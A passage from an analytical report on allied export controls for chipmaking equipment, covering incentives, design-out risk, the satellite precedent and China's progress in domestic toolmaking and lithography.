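Threats and incentives can work together. Suppose, with invented figures, that matching the controls would cost an ally 13 units in lost sales and retaliation. If the ally refused and Washington stepped in, the ally would suffer the same 13 units, because less retaliation would balance the loss of control over its licences. If the ally thinks there is a probability $p$ that Washington will really act, the incentive it needs is

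$$\text{incentive} = 13 - 13p$$

With no threat, the ally would want the full 13 units. If it thought the threat was 80 per cent likely, 2.6 units would be enough. It would want something unless it was certain of the threat.

The calculation does not account for how angry a threat can make allied governments. In 1982 the threat became the main dispute, and governments that might have negotiated over turbines instead ordered their companies to deliver them. American officials could reduce that risk by making each ally a specific offer before the countdown to the deadline begins. The committee text in the U.S. Congress requires officials to assess what incentives allies might need, but it provides no money for those incentives.

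## Whether third countries will build equipment without American technology

American rules cover a Dutch or Japanese machine only if it has some connection to American technology. A toolmaker that wants to keep its Chinese customers can try to break that connection by replacing American parts and software, or by moving work out of the United States. If many companies did this, Washington would lose influence over their exports, and American suppliers would lose orders even for machines that never go to China.

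A shift by third countries to equipment without American technology is still mostly a fear. American toolmakers have moved production to South-East Asia, but there seems to be no well-documented case of a Japanese, European or South Korean company redesigning a machine to escape American rules, though a company that had done so would have little reason to disclose it.

### How a company would remove American technology

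To find out what is American, the toolmaker first has to trace every part, including those inside modules it buys from others, and check which ones would need an American licence on their own. This is a big job, since even the laser that TRUMPF supplies for EUV machines has 457,329 parts, according to The Machine Behind AI's *Semiconductor Equipment*.

How much American content a company has to replace depends on the limit in the American rule. Under the usual 25 per cent limit on controlled American content, a company slightly over may only have to replace one or two expensive parts, but if the limit is zero, it has to replace every controlled American part.

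Next, the toolmaker needs new suppliers. A pump or power supply may be fairly easy to swap, since many machines accept competing versions. If an American company is the only maker of a part, the toolmaker has to develop an alternative or pay someone else to do it.

Customers then have to accept the redesigned machine. A different power supply may slightly alter the charged gas in an etching machine, which changes the shape of the holes it etches. A chipmaker therefore qualifies a new machine by running test wafers, comparing them with those from the old machine and watching the results for months. Intel was so wary of small differences that it adopted a policy called "Copy Exactly", under which its factories used identical machines and settings. A news report carried by the American radio station WDEZ lists lengthy qualification among the hurdles facing Chinese toolmakers, and a Japanese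 toolmaker with a redesigned machine would face a milder version of the same problem.

The toolmaker could avoid some of this by selling the redesigned machine only in China. One Japanese executive, quoted in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, said his company would develop "duplicate supply chains", one for each bloc. Other customers could then keep buying the original machine, but the toolmaker would have to split production and supply two sets of spare parts.

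Finally, the company may have to move factories and people. A machine built in California falls under American law wherever it goes, and a separate rule limits what US citizens may do for advanced Chinese factories. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese customers had begun to require foreign suppliers, including American ones, to ship from outside the United States and keep US citizens out of the supply chain.

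### Parts that are hard to replace

The congressional committee text of the MATCH Act suggests that officials assess several parts as possible chokepoints. They include electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer in place with static electricity, and matching networks, which help deliver radio-frequency power to the gas in an etching machine. Many of these parts have suppliers outside the United States. For example, Abachy's *Yole Semiconductor Equipment Subsystems Suppliers Drive Production* names the Swiss company Comet alongside the American companies Advanced Energy and MKS as suppliers of radio-frequency power. The difficulty ratings below are judgements.

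| Part | American suppliers | Suppliers elsewhere | Difficulty of replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV light source | Cymer | Gigaphoton (Japan) | Moderate |
| EUV light source | Cymer | None selling a complete source | Very high |
| Radio-frequency power | Advanced Energy, MKS | Comet (Switzerland), Daihen (Japan), TRUMPF (Germany) | Moderate |
| Electrostatic chucks | Applied Materials, Lam Research | NGK, TOTO and Kyocera (Japan) | Low to moderate |
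| Control software | Various, including Wind River | Toolmakers' own engineers, open-source software | Moderate, but slow |
| Processors and programmable chips | AMD, Altera, Intel | Some, but their factories use American machines | Very high |

ASML's light sources come from Cymer, a Californian subsidiary that it bought in 2013 for €1.95 billion. To replace Cymer's products, ASML would have to buy from Gigaphoton, which also supplies its rival Nikon, or move Cymer's work out of California, and either would take time.

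Chips are the biggest obstacle, because the broadest American rule covers any machine that contains a chip made with American equipment. McGuire considers it "nearly impossible" to design around this rule because a company would have to remove American technology from the whole chip supply chain. McGuire estimates that a factory using only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing better than 90-nanometre chips, a generation from 2004. A toolmaker could perhaps run some of its controls on chips like these, but it would then depend on China instead of the United States, and its machine might be slower.

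A partial redesign could still weaken American controls. If Washington claimed control over a Japanese etching machine because of one Taiwanese chip inside, it would need a way to make the manufacturer comply. The obvious way is to threaten to withhold American parts, but that threat would matter less to a company that no longer needed them.

### What companies have done since 2020

The best evidence concerns American companies moving production. CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints* (2022) found that Applied Materials did about half its manufacturing in Singapore. Overseas sites made up 40 per cent of the company's major floor space in 2020, up from 13 per cent in 2005. For KLA, the share rose from nothing to 67 per cent. The companies wanted to be near Asian customers, hire engineers and use factories they had acquired. Export controls can't explain most of the shift, since they were fairly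 limited until 2019. But the three largest American toolmakers all told investors that they could supply blacklisted Chinese chipmakers from their overseas factories if necessary.

The three companies seem to have shipped more equipment to China from other countries as the controls tightened. CSIS compared their equipment sales to China with American exports of chipmaking equipment there. Sales were 1.6 times exports in 2021 and 3.1 times exports in 2024, so at least two-thirds of the 2024 sales must have shipped from other countries. In 2025 China imported $5.7 billion of chipmaking equipment from Singapore and $3.4 billion from Malaysia, but only about $2 billion directly from the United States, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. Chinese tariffs on American goods may explain part of the 2025 figures.

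The companies have moved production of these machines, but they still contain American technology. Since December 2024, moving production has offered less protection from American export controls, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended those controls to some equipment shipped from countries such as Singapore and Malaysia.

Companies based in allied countries have had less reason to change anything. In October 2022 ASML told investors that its machines contained only limited American technology and that it could keep shipping all but its EUV models from the Netherlands. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study from the European Commission's research centre, estimates that American controls raised equipment exports to China from other supplier countries by an average of 66 per cent. The increase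 was 139 per cent for the EU and 65 per cent for Japan. The data end in August 2024, before the broadest American rule.

The study found no significant fall in American equipment exports, so it doesn't show that all these sales came at American companies' expense. Much of the European increase was probably lithography machines, which American companies don't make. But the study suggests that allied toolmakers could sell far more to China without redesigning anything. They would have a stronger motive to redesign their equipment without American technology if Washington ended their exemption from the December 2024 rule.

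Most warnings about redesign have come from interested parties. SEMI, which represents toolmakers, predicted in August 2020 that American restrictions on Huawei would lead foreign customers to ask for equipment without American technology. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch et al., 2024) argues that companies selling to China now avoid American technology where they can, sometimes even when no rule applies, because the rules are complicated and change often. It considers deposition, etching, measurement and testing machines most at risk. Two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, paid for the work, as the paper discloses. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* calls the toolmakers' claims of harm "far overblown".

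European governments have so far objected to American control without publicly asking their companies to drop American parts. Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, called the MATCH Act "extremely unwise" in December 2026, according to the Chinese state media report *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026). If the act became law, a government that objected this strongly might subsidise redesigning equipment to avoid American parts.

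### When a redesign pays

A redesign makes commercial sense if the profit it can be expected to save is larger than its costs:

$$q \times \pi \times T > C + (\ell \times T)$$

Here $\pi$ is the yearly profit on the sales that an American rule threatens, $T$ is the number of years the company expects to sell the redesigned machine, and $C$ is the one-off cost of the redesign. The yearly loss $\ell$ arises because the new machine is slower, less reliable or more expensive to build. Finally, $q$ is the probability that the company can sell the new machine but couldn't have sold the old one.

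All the figures below are invented, and the money is in millions of dollars.

| Situation | $\pi$ | $T$ | $q$ | Profit saved | Redesign cost | Performance loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% content limit | 200 | 5 | 50% | 500 | 150 | 50 | +300 |
| Zero limit | 200 | 5 | 50% | 500 | 500 | 150 | −150 |
| Zero limit, longer horizon | 200 | 10 | 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 300 | +200 |
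| Zero limit, twice the sales covered | 400 | 5 | 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 150 | +350 |
| Rule also covers chips made with American machines | 400 | 10 | 5% | 200 | 3,000 | 1,000 | −3,800 |
| Zero limit, own government matches the controls | 200 | 10 | 5% | 100 | 500 | 300 | −700 |

With a 25 per cent limit, the company replaces a few parts, and five years of sales easily cover the cost. With a zero limit, it has to replace every controlled American part and needs a little over seven years of sales to cover the cost.

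A wider American rule can therefore make companies more or less likely to redesign their products without American technology. Redesign becomes more attractive if the rule covers more products or buyers, because more profit is at risk. It becomes more expensive and less likely to work if the rule covers more kinds of connection to American technology. The worst rule for Washington is one that threatens a lot of sales but that companies can avoid by changing a few parts.

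A longer horizon matters less to a company that prefers early profit. If the company discounts future profit by 10 per cent a year, the ten-year case changes from a gain of $200 million to a loss of about $70 million. A government may be more patient, and a subsidy of about $70 million would be enough to change the company's decision.

The formula also leaves out the risk of angering Washington. When the United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019, some Japanese equipment makers stopped supplying certain Chinese companies, and their executives didn't cite the 25 per cent rule as the reason, according to the Oman Observer's *Top Japanese chip firms honour US blacklist of Chinese companies*. If companies hold back even where American law may not require it, they gain less from getting outside its reach.

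### Satellites after 1999

People who expect toolmakers to remove American technology often point to commercial satellites. The Hinrich Foundation's *Chipping away at global semiconductor supply chains* makes this comparison and adds that no country appears able to build chips or equipment entirely without American technology in the short run, but that the short run in this industry is only a few years.

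In 1996 the American government moved commercial satellites from its arms list to the less strict list for dual-use goods. Two Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites had failed in 1995 and 1996, and the satellite makers Hughes and Loral allegedly helped the Chinese launch company find out why. American officials feared that the advice would also improve China's missiles, and both companies later paid large fines. Congress ordered satellites back onto the arms list, effective March 1999.

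The arms rules, known as ITAR, did not exempt products with small amounts of American content. A single listed part could bring a whole European satellite under American control and keep it off a Chinese rocket. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite, and a Chinese rocket launched the first one in April 2005. European companies that had given up American components had the Chinese market largely to themselves, according to a SpaceNews editorial.

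American companies lost market share. They won 75 per cent of contracts for commercial geostationary satellites between 1995 and 1999, but only 38 per cent in the first seven months of 2000, according to Via Satellite (2000). TerraDaily gives 45 per cent for the whole year. Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008), using industry association figures, puts the American share at 61 per cent in 2000 and 41 per cent in 2005. Alcatel's share rose from about 10 per cent in 1998 to over 20 per cent in 2004, according to The Space Review. It estimates that the arms rules had cost American manufacturers between $2.5 billion and $6 billion.

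Hoffner (2020) challenges this account most thoroughly in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, pointing out that studies blaming the rules usually stopped at 2008. By 2013, while the arms rules still applied, the American share of manufacturing revenue had climbed to 69 per cent, higher than before 1999. Two years earlier, William Reinsch, the former export control official who later led the chip equipment study, had described the market share as "permanently lost" (quoted in Via Satellite, *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry*, 2011).

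Hoffner also blames the collapse of the dot-com boom, which bankrupted satellite operators and badly hurt American manufacturers. The timing supports part of this argument. American orders dropped in 2000, two years before Alcatel offered its redesigned satellite, so the redesign can't have caused that drop. Slow licensing might have caused it, but there were too few orders to be sure. Californian companies announced 13 orders that year and European companies 16, so a few contracts could change each side's share a great deal.

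The 2013 rebound isn't decisive either. The industry's revenue totals include satellites built for governments, and European manufacturers could hardly compete for American military orders. American companies might have done even better under looser rules. In a government survey covering 2009 to 2012, 257 respondents said the rules had encouraged foreign organisations to design out or avoid American space products, though most of these respondents had an interest in looser rules.

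Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, had dropped the ITAR-free satellite line by 2013. Alcatel had failed at the first step, which was to identify the American parts. A State Department investigation found that the line's most profitable model had always contained controlled American parts, for which several American suppliers had neglected to get export licences.

The controls persuaded a large European company to attempt a redesign, and American companies probably lost some orders because of the controls. But the evidence doesn't show that redesign caused most of the fall in market share. Some European buyers had other reasons to avoid American parts. SpaceNews reported that the European Space Agency had complained that it couldn't inspect them properly for quality.

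A satellite maker could escape the arms rules by removing American parts. Escaping would be harder for a maker of chipmaking equipment, because the broadest chip rule also covers parts made with American machines. But the equipment maker could gain much more, because factories in China buy more than a third of the world's chipmaking equipment.

### Agreements with countries outside the group

CoCom faced a similar problem in the 1980s. Companies in neutral European countries and in Asia could resell Western technology to the Soviet bloc or make equivalents. The United States and other members therefore sought cooperation from countries that wouldn't or couldn't join, including Austria, Finland, Sweden, Switzerland, Singapore and South Korea.

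In a typical arrangement, the importer's government certified that a machine would not be re-exported without its permission, and could later confirm that the machine had arrived. In return, a 1985 American law let officials give cooperating countries the same easier licensing as CoCom members. A Swiss company could then get American components faster, while Switzerland could remain formally neutral.

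These governments were more willing to stop the resale of an American computer than to restrict one their own companies had made. A promise not to resell American goods doesn't cover a machine redesigned to contain no American parts, so a modern agreement with South Korea, Israel or Singapore would have to include equipment made there. Washington could again offer easier licences for American parts, which would also give companies a reason to keep using them.

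### Reviews of foreign availability

American law once required officials to check whether an export control still had any effect. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979 and later amendments, a company could ask the Commerce Department to review whether communist countries could get a comparable item elsewhere, in sufficient quantity and quality to make the American control ineffective.

If officials found that a controlled product was available from a foreign supplier, they had to remove the licence requirement unless the president decided that this would harm national security. If the president did, the government had to negotiate with the supplier's government for up to 18 months to end the foreign sales. In 1989 the Commerce Department freed a common type of personal computer from licensing after finding that buyers could get similar machines from several countries, and the Defense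 Department objected.

A review of this kind would suit chipmaking equipment because it considers one item at a time. Suppose a South Korean company began to sell China a good etching machine made without American parts. Officials would estimate how many machines the company could make each year and how well they worked. If the company could meet most of China's need, Washington would have to win Seoul's cooperation or accept that its own control mainly cost American companies sales. Because exporters have a reason to exaggerate what foreign rivals can do, officials would need to test a machine or talk to factories that use it.

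The MATCH Act's annual review would consider only what China and the other countries of concern can make. If South Korea made a controlled machine, Washington would have to press it to adopt matching controls. The bill thus keeps the old procedure's negotiations but removes the option of dropping an ineffective control.

### Narrower rules or matching controls

Critics of broad American rules want Washington to narrow them. CSET warned in 2022 that the foreign direct product rule could stop companies from shipping from overseas factories in the short run, but would encourage them to remove American technology over time. Reinsch and colleagues would keep strict controls on machines without a substitute, such as EUV lithography machines, and limit unilateral controls on the rest. Foreign companies would then have less profit at risk, and so less reason to redesign their equipment without American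 technology.

CSIS replies that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits. Part of its evidence is that the Chinese memory maker YMTC began a large effort to replace American technology in 2019, before any significant American control applied to it. But the United States is much more likely to target YMTC than a European toolmaker, and YMTC has less to lose from breaking with American suppliers. ASML would be risking its relations with the United States for the sake of its sales in China, which made up only 27 per cent of its revenue in 2025, according to another CSIS paper.

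Redesigning equipment to avoid American technology would lose most of its benefit if the supplier's own government matched the American controls. If the Dutch government refuses a licence for an immersion machine, ASML cannot export it, even after spending years replacing its Californian light sources. Just Security argues that matching allied controls would make the foreign direct product rule "moot" for this reason, and McGuire would exempt allies from the American rule once their controls were fully equivalent.

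Matching controls discourage companies from redesigning equipment without American technology only if every country with a capable supplier adopts them. A Dutch ban would not discourage an Israeli company from redesigning a measurement machine. Allies must also license exports as strictly as the United States does, or they could approve sales of redesigned machines that Washington would have refused.

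Even then, a Dutch or Japanese company would have some reason to redesign its equipment without American parts, because it might fear that Washington would later widen its rules or use its control over parts in an unrelated trade dispute. The MATCH Act's committee text would do little to reassure the company, since it doesn't guarantee that American control would end if the company's government adopted matching controls. If Washington publicly promised to leave licensing to any government with matching controls, companies would have more reason to keep buying American parts.

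## How fast China replaces foreign equipment

Chinese toolmakers supplied roughly a quarter to a third of the equipment that factories in China bought in 2025, up from about a tenth in the early 2020s. They do well in etching, deposition and cleaning, less well in measurement, and have barely begun in lithography. Chipmakers are testing a few Chinese immersion machines. China's EUV prototype had apparently not exposed any wafers by August 2026. An allied ban on a machine matters only while China lacks a good substitute, so some controls will stay useful much longer than others.

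### Domestic share by machine type

The most quoted figure for the share of equipment that China's chip industry sources domestically is 35 per cent for 2025. It comes from the China Semiconductor Industry Association and is ten percentage points above the association's 2024 figure, as van Gerven reported in *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (2026). Yole Group, a market research company, puts the 2025 share at 23.2 per cent and expects it to reach 39 per cent in 2030.

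It isn't clear what the 35 per cent measures. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) describes it as a share of installed machines, while *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes it as a share of purchases. It is more likely a share of purchases. If a fifth of the machines in use at the end of 2025 were new, Chinese companies would have had to make three-quarters of the new ones to raise their share of the total from 25 to 35 per cent.

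World market shares give a rough check on how much of the Chinese market domestic toolmakers supply. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026), a CSET update, estimates these toolmakers' share of world sales for each type of machine. Factories in China bought 36.5 per cent of the world's equipment in 2025. If Chinese toolmakers sold only at home, and these factories bought the same mix of machines as everyone else, dividing the toolmakers' share of world sales by 36.5 per cent would give their share of the Chinese market.

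| Machine type, 2025 (%) | China's share of world sales | Calculated share of home market | Home share, industry association | Home share, Yole Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing | 12.6 | 35 | – | Over 30 |
| Etching and cleaning | 10.2 | 28 | Over 40 (etching only) | Over 30 |
| Deposition | 9.8 | 27 | Over 40 | Over 30 |
| Measurement | – | – | 25 | About 12 |
| Lithography | 0.2 | 0.5 | 18 | Far lower than the others |

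The calculated figures are closer to those in Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* than to the association's. The gap is widest in lithography, where most of the association's 18 per cent consists of machines for older chips and for packaging. CSIS estimates that domestic lithography meets about 1 per cent of China's needs.

China's largest gain in 2025 was in ion implanters, the machines that fire charged atoms into silicon, where its world share rose by 2.8 percentage points. Its share of deposition equipment rose by 2.4 points. Chinese companies lost share in every major category of packaging and testing equipment.

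### Quality and volume

Naura, China's largest toolmaker, had revenue of 27.1 billion yuan (about $4 billion) in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 6 billion in all of 2020. The etching specialist AMEC had more than 8,800 process chambers on over 220 production lines by June 2026, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). One machine usually has several chambers, so there are far fewer machines than chambers.

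Chinese etching and deposition machines are already at or near the standard for advanced chips, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. They may be slower, though, and their makers couldn't quickly build enough to replace all of Tokyo Electron's machines. The memory maker YMTC aims for 70 per cent domestic equipment but still depends on foreign machines for its most advanced chips, as Li (2026) reports in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*.

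Fast growth has not made the industry very profitable. Nine of ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased revenue by between 14 and 49 per cent in the first half of 2026, but their gross margins mostly didn't improve (Hsiao, 2026, *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*). Dozens of companies sell similar machines, according to an industry official in Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply* (2026). In March 2026 the heads of Naura and YMTC and a co-founder of SMIC called the industry "small, fragmented, and weak". They wanted the government to consolidate it, which gave them a reason to emphasise its weaknesses.

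Some chipmakers also hesitate to try local machines. In May 2026, SMIC's founder and AMEC's chief executive publicly urged them to test more of these machines on their production lines, Tom's Hardware reported. This reluctance is probably hardest to overcome for measurement machines, because a factory that relies on a faulty one may not notice that its other machines are ruining wafers.

### The domestic-content requirement

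Since December 2025, chipmakers in China have reportedly had to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic companies to get an expansion approved. The rule appears to be unofficial and not entirely new. Che's *China advances in chip tool self-sufficiency but lithography still a 'choke point'* described an unwritten 70 per cent rule in Chinese factories in 2024. Beijing also wants Chinese machines to make up 70 per cent of the equipment for older types of chip by 2027, according to TrendForce (2026).

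A chipmaker can meet the 50 per cent requirement without buying a single Chinese lithography machine. Suppose a new factory spends 35 per cent of its equipment budget on lithography and measurement, and imports all of it. It would then have to spend 77 per cent of the remaining budget on Chinese machines:

$$\frac{50}{100 - 35} \approx 77\%$$

The rule therefore threatens sales by Lam Research and Tokyo Electron much more than sales by ASML. It also makes allied controls on ordinary etching and deposition machines less costly than they look. A Japanese ban, for example, would cost Tokyo Electron only the sales that Beijing would otherwise have let it keep.

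### Immersion machines on trial

Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026 that SMEE's most advanced lithography machine in volume production is a dry DUV model for 90-nanometre chips. SMEE says a customer is in the last stage of testing its 28-nanometre immersion machine.

A second Chinese immersion machine comes from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company spun out of the toolmaker SiCarrier. SMIC began testing it in 2025, and the Financial Times compared it to a model that ASML launched in 2008. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin, July 2026) reported that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE and begun production. Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Two days later, *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported that Aishengna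 had delivered the first five.

In September the Financial Times reported a target of 12 machines by the end of 2026 and named Yuliangsheng as the maker, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive* (2026). The two targets may describe the same programme, so adding them together could count the same machines twice. Either target is much smaller than the 129 machines ASML shipped in 2024.

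Huawei seems to be coordinating the effort. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* that Huawei invests in parts suppliers and helps get their machines into factories. This could matter as much as the engineering, because a new machine improves only if a chipmaker is willing to risk wafers on it.

Forecasts differ widely. The Swiss bank UBS expects China to reach high-volume manufacturing of immersion machines in two to five years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected commercial-scale production only in the mid-2030s. The July news concerned a handful of machines on trial, which is far from commercial scale, though ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented it as an embarrassment for that forecast.

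### The EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed an EUV prototype early that year. The machine produced EUV light but had made no chips. The government wants it to make chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

A Huawei executive, Richard Yu, has since confirmed that China is developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source. ASML's production machines use about 600 watts, so a machine with Langdao's source would need about forty times as long to expose the same wafer, other things being equal. The company expects to sell the source in three to five years.

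In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean professor who specializes in EUV, suspects that China's announcements of EUV progress are partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that their controls are futile. Another professor, Kim Hyung-joon, points out in the same article that state-backed projects need results to attract more money.

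UBS doesn't expect China to have a viable EUV machine within a decade. Its analysts studied patents on light sources and lasers, and concluded that China is roughly where ASML was in 2004, fifteen years before ASML mass-produced EUV machines. Chinese engineers could move faster than ASML did because they know which approach worked, and at least one of their leading researchers used to work at ASML. But they can't buy optics from Zeiss, as ASML could.

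### What a prototype does not show

A prototype shows that a design can work at least once, but a chipmaker needs a machine that works all day for years. When the July news came out, JP Morgan analysts wrote that "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs" are what matter. Aishengna has published no figures for any of these.

Output depends on speed and on uptime, the share of the time a machine is fit to work:

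$$\text{wafer exposures per year} = 8{,}760 \times \text{uptime} \times \text{wafers per hour}$$

Most of the immersion machines that ASML sold to China in 2024 can expose at least 275 wafers an hour, according to the American Enterprise Institute. At that speed and 90 per cent uptime, one machine would make about 2.2 million exposures a year. If a new Chinese machine exposed 100 wafers an hour and ran half the time, it would make about 440,000, and the 20 machines planned for 2027 would do the work of about four from ASML. The Chinese figures and both uptimes are invented, but new machines often have low throughput and uptime.

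Overlay, or alignment accuracy, determines how many of those exposures produce working chips. In December 2025 SMEE won a government contract for a dry DUV machine with an overlay of 15 nanometres, about six times the limit in the Dutch controls. An immersion machine should be much more accurate. If it weren't, most chips made with multi-patterning would fail.

The supply of parts is the other unknown. Engineers can build one prototype from hand-picked or second-hand components, but a production line must keep getting identical lenses and lasers, plus spares for every machine already delivered.

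### Imported parts

Chinese immersion machines still depend on foreign parts. Tom's Hardware reported that late deliveries of components limited the 2026 plan to about five machines, and many of the critical components come from Japan. If Japan required export licences for those parts and refused to grant them, it could probably keep China from reaching 20 machines in 2027. The effect would be weaker a few years later, once Chinese suppliers had caught up.

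Yuliangsheng's machine reportedly uses projection lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The lenses may have come from the second-hand market. If so, a German licence requirement for new lenses would achieve little, and governments would need to watch sales of used machines instead. Second-hand supply is limited, and a lens taken from a working ASML machine in China adds no capacity because the old machine can no longer print.

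China may close the gap in light sources first. Beijing RSLaser, which Huawei's investment arm backs, already supplies them for SMEE's older machines. China is much further behind in photoresist, and its companies have less than 1 per cent of the market for the kind that immersion machines use, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James 2026). A ban on photoresist would stop Chinese and Dutch machines alike, so Beijing would probably see it as much more hostile than a ban on lenses.

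SMEE claimed in November 2026 that Chinese companies supply more than 90 per cent of the key components in its machines for wafer factories, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Such percentages are a poor guide to independence, because SMEE still can't build the machines without foreign help if the remaining components include the lens.

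Component controls that name particular buyers can also fail when exporters don't recognise a buyer's links to a listed company. The United States has blacklisted SMEE and SiCarrier, but an exporter in Osaka might not connect either with Aishengna, a little-known company that has no website and shares an address with Yuliangsheng. A countrywide control on lithography parts wouldn't depend on recognising the buyer.

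### Running foreign machines without servicing

Allied governments could also make the machines already in China less useful by stopping the manufacturers from servicing them. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and warns that China's could run indefinitely if they keep receiving it. According to ChinaTalk, some experts expect the most advanced foreign machines to stop working within a year of losing maintenance.

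ChinaTalk doubts that factories would stop so quickly. ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly hire their field engineers in China, directly or through subcontractors, and many would probably stay and work for the chipmakers at higher pay. ASML sends specialists from abroad only for certain jobs. Chinese factories already use independent engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running, according to Tom's Hardware.

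Parts would probably be harder to replace than people. The laser in a DUV machine wears out, and the usual suppliers are Cymer and Gigaphoton. RSLaser might supply a substitute, but nobody has shown publicly that a Chinese laser works well in one of ASML's better machines. Unauthorised companies sell copies of many other parts, made from leaked designs. Former ASML engineers would lose access to the company's software updates and to colleagues who have seen the same fault elsewhere.

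US rules have largely kept American companies' engineers out of advanced Chinese factories since October 2022, but SMIC has kept making advanced chips and has introduced a newer process. Its American etching and measurement machines evidently didn't all fail within a year, unless SMIC replaced them. Lithography would be a harder test, because SMIC could buy etching machines from Tokyo Electron but has no good alternative to ASML.

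The speed of decline matters a great deal. The table starts with 300 immersion machines and assumes that a fixed share of the remaining machines fails each year and is not repaired. All the numbers are invented.

| Share lost each year | Left after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 3 | 0 |
| 30% | 210 | 147 | 103 |
| 10% | 270 | 243 | 219 |

Even if only 30 per cent of the machines stopped working in the first year, China would lose 90, far more than its own toolmakers could replace. But machines would lose accuracy before they stopped, so a factory could move worn ones to making older types of chip and keep its best ones for AI chips. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that the 90 or so machines China bought in 2024 alone have far more printing capacity than Huawei needed for the 800,000 AI chips it reportedly shipped in 2025. A servicing ban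 might therefore reduce output of chips for cars and appliances long before it affected the AI chips that worry the US government.

### Whether controls speed up replacement

Critics argue that export controls created the demand that Chinese toolmakers had lacked. China's government began a programme to develop chipmaking equipment in 2006 and increased its support from 2014, according to The China Project's *U.S. semiconductor export controls might actually give China the edge*. Yet Chinese machines had only 10 to 15 per cent of the home market before allied controls tightened, because few chipmakers wanted them, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

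A chipmaker that could buy the best American etching machine had little reason to risk wafers on an untested Chinese one. Export controls took that choice away from advanced factories and made other factories fear they would be next. Chinese toolmakers gained orders, subsidies, and customers who would report faults from real production lines, which toolmakers need to improve their machines.

Economists have found that Chinese companies affected by export controls raised their research spending by 49 per cent and their patenting by 41 per cent, while domestic suppliers of the controlled goods more than quadrupled their patent applications related to those goods. This is good evidence that the controls increased effort, but weaker evidence that they led to better machines, since a company can file many patents without building a machine that SMIC would buy.

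Defenders of the controls reply that China was already set on replacing foreign equipment. Its 2015 plan, Made in China 2025, aimed for a 30 per cent domestic share by 2025, and the industry association's figure is only five points higher. CSIS argued in a 2024 paper, summarised by Export Compliance Daily, that no American policy, not even lifting the controls, would persuade China to give up. CSIS also noted that Chinese companies came to lead in solar panels and electric cars without controls to spur them on, though it warned against drawing firm conclusions from such examples.

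No published study seems to compare controlled with uncontrolled types of machine, but CSET's figures allow a crude comparison. Japan's 2023 controls did not add polishing machines or ion implanters. China has its highest world share in polishing machines and made its biggest gain of 2025 in ion implanters. Its share in lithography, which is under the tightest controls, has hardly changed. This is only weak evidence that controls slow replacement, because governments chose to control the machines that are hardest to make, and China would probably have made less progress on those anyway. American rules also bar sales of ordinary polishing machines to advanced factories, so polishing machines aren't really uncontrolled.

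A better test would follow one type of machine, such as general-purpose etching machines, in the 14-nanometre factories that American rules cover and the 28-nanometre factories they mostly spare. Suppose the Chinese share of such purchases rose from 10 to 40 per cent at the 14-nanometre factories and from 10 to 30 per cent at the others. The effect of the controls would then be

$$(40 - 10) - (30 - 10) = 10 \text{ percentage points}$$

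and the other 20 points would reflect everything that affected both groups, such as subsidies and better Chinese machines. These figures are invented too, because chipmakers don't publish their purchases in such detail. The method would also miss some of the effect if the 28-nanometre factories switched because they feared future controls. Researchers would need data from before the domestic-content requirement, which now pushes both kinds of factory towards Chinese machines.

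Controls could speed up replacement and still be worthwhile. Suppose China would make good immersion machines by 2040 if it could keep buying ASML's, but a complete ban starting in 2027 leads it to do so by 2032. China would go five years without new machines, but its dependence would end eight years earlier. Someone who thinks the next few years of AI will be decisive might accept that exchange. Benson and Linafelter would reject it because they want the United States to export more so that China stays dependent.

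The trade-off between restricting China's access to equipment and encouraging it to build its own is worst when allies don't coordinate. Starting in 2022, American controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to develop their own machines, but ASML kept selling China large numbers of immersion lithography machines for about two more years.

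## How to tell whether the coordination works

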